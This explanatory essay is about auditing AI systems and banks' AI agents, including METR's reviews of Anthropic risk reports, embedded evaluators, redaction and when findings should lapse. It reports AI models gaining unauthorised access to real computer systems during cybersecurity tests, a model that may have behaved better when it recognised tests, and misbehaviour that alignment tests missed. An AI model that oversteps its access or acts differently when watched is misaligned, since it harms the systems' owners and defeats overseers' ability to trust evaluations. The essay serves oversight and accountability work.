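If a system and its auditor each miss 20% of forgeries, 4% get past both when their misses are uncorrelated. The figure rises to 12% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 20% with a perfect correlation, at which point the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little. If the shared model causes both systems to miss the same 15% of forgeries, at least 15% will get through however many auditors use that model, but a single unrelated auditor could reduce the figure to 4%.

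The 4% is optimistic because some forgeries are hard for everyone to detect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people working separately wrote 27 versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, with a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is an illustration, because they assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses had a shared cause and that the internal team would report a fault 60% of the time. They found that the audit would reveal nothing in half of the fault classes whatever those two values were, though this depends on how they set up their model of the audit.

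A record can also be incomplete even if it is impossible to falsify. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification service that took fingerprints of thousands of web pages. For 74 addresses, it stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes, so those fingerprints probably covered only part of each page. They recommend noting in every important record whether it is complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

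In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. An auditor who had received only the first 141,000 transcripts could have checked every one without learning about the fourth incident.

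### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

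On 20 October, METR published a review of that argument. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their work as "relatively lightweight". By Brundage and colleagues' descriptions, that puts the review at the bottom of the scale or below it.

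The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A clean result is weak evidence of safety if the test would probably come out clean whether or not the danger exists.

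METR had raised similar doubts in March, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It warned that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognised them, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if people hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

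In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Without other evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion, but it judged the risk to be very low because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation.

In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not all of its reasoning. Someone who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would probably trust Anthropic's next report too much.

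The public version of the August report also leaves out some examples that Jurkovic and colleagues read in the internal version. They write in their review that these examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers can't judge how serious the examples are without seeing them.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented on a draft, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its methodology, but did not change its conclusions. Even a veto that a company seldom uses can mislead the public, because readers see only the reviews the company allows. For its March and May reviews, METR published the original alongside the updated version, with an appendix on the differences, which is a useful safeguard against less visible influence.

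### Auditors placed inside companies

Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic changed its terms. Five days before the review was published, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

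Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed this arrangement for the whole industry a month earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A company could secretly break a promise to slow down, so he wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, check whether it keeps its commitments and report incidents. He cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent. Anthropic adds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can read the unpublished material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

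The proposal addresses a weakness in current practice. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to companies' live internal systems, which makes it hard to check whether internal safeguards work.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that Amodei was being "extremely naive". He argues that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks on Fridays make friends there and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. But the easiest way to talk to a company's staff is to work among them, which creates the risk he warns about.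 Replacing the auditors regularly and barring the company from hiring them for some years afterwards could reduce that risk.

Chiodo and Edwards also object to redaction. Anthropic keeps the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Amodei has promised the company won't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects companies to make these decisions for political and commercial reasons.

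Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and rejects the comparison with bank supervision because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

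Two assessments that METR published in November offer some evidence on these objections. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR was evidently free to publish a disagreement about something important, though this doesn't show that it would stay as independent after years inside the company.

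The objection to redaction has held up better. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether METR chose the right one.

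Some redactions leave out little that matters to a report's conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that redacted information wasn't important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Readers should look for a similar statement in any redacted report.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She thinks outside scientists should have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust that they judged every difficult question correctly. If evaluators publish only an overall verdict, outsiders can't tell a careful verdict from one that is too friendly to the company. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The November assessment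 falls well short of her standard, and it would help if someone other than Anthropic decided which redactions were necessary.

### What companies must do, and what they do

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they set dates for carrying it out. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan reports that the companies must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on time and publish nothing for years.

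Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the law's section on safety frameworks. That section requires each developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But the audit covers only compliance with the law, and a company could comply and still have a dangerous model. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit.

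Readers also have no equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections to help them judge whether AI auditors do good work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body to set standards for auditors and revoke the accreditation of those that fall short. The gap matters for banks too, because US regulators left AI agents out of their guidance on validating models.

Even a good audit achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and other evaluators. The reports contain 1,120 findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, then looked for companies' responses to the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk.

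For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the evaluation. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as unresponsive, so companies may have acted on many more than the other 25 findings, though outsiders can't tell how many. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy in some documented way, but only one had led to binding action.

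The bank can avoid this ambiguity by replying publicly to each finding, saying what it will change, who is responsible and when the auditor will retest it. If it decides not to act on a finding, it should explain why.

### When a finding should lapse

An AI audit is mostly useful as evidence of how a system will behave next, so it can go out of date in a way that an audit of a past year's financial accounts doesn't. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

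The bank's auditor could publish a list like this with her report:

| Change | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | All three lapse |
| The bank rewrites the instructions on when to refuse | All three lapse |
| An account system returns dates in a new format | The error and checking rates lapse for requests that depend on those dates |
| Self-employed borrowers rise from 2% to 20% of requests | The overall rates lapse, but separate results for each type of borrower still hold |
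| The bank shortens the twelve-month income test | The error rate lapses, because the auditor judged decisions by the old rule |
| The bank redesigns a web page that the agent never reads | None lapse |

Some changes are hard to classify in advance, and a supplier may update a model without telling anyone, so the auditor can save 200 of her test requests and rerun them regularly. When she ran identical requests twice, 7.5% got different decisions, so about 15 of the 200 should differ by chance. If 25 or more differ, she has good reason to treat the findings as lapsed until she can test further.

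A result near 15 is less reassuring about rare errors. Even if none of the 200 decisions contained a serious error, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which is above the bank's limit. A quick rerun can therefore show that an agent has changed, but it can't renew a finding that serious errors occur in under 1% of cases. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining automated monitoring of fast-changing parts, reviews after major releases or incidents, and periodic deep assessments of slower-changing ones, such as how a company makes safety decisions.

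A bad finding, unlike a good one, should not lapse when the agent is updated. Otherwise the bank could make a small change to the agent and announce that the finding no longer applied. The auditor should mark the failed criterion as unresolved, and the bank should keep any restrictions on the agent until it passes a new test.

The reason behind a finding also affects how long the finding stays valid. METR thought the misalignment risk was low mainly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason becomes weaker with each more capable model, whereas a finding based on proven safeguards might still hold after an upgrade that kept them in place. The August report was mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed second model. By the time METR's review of it came out on 20 October, Anthropic had already published the safety documentation for Mythos 5.1.
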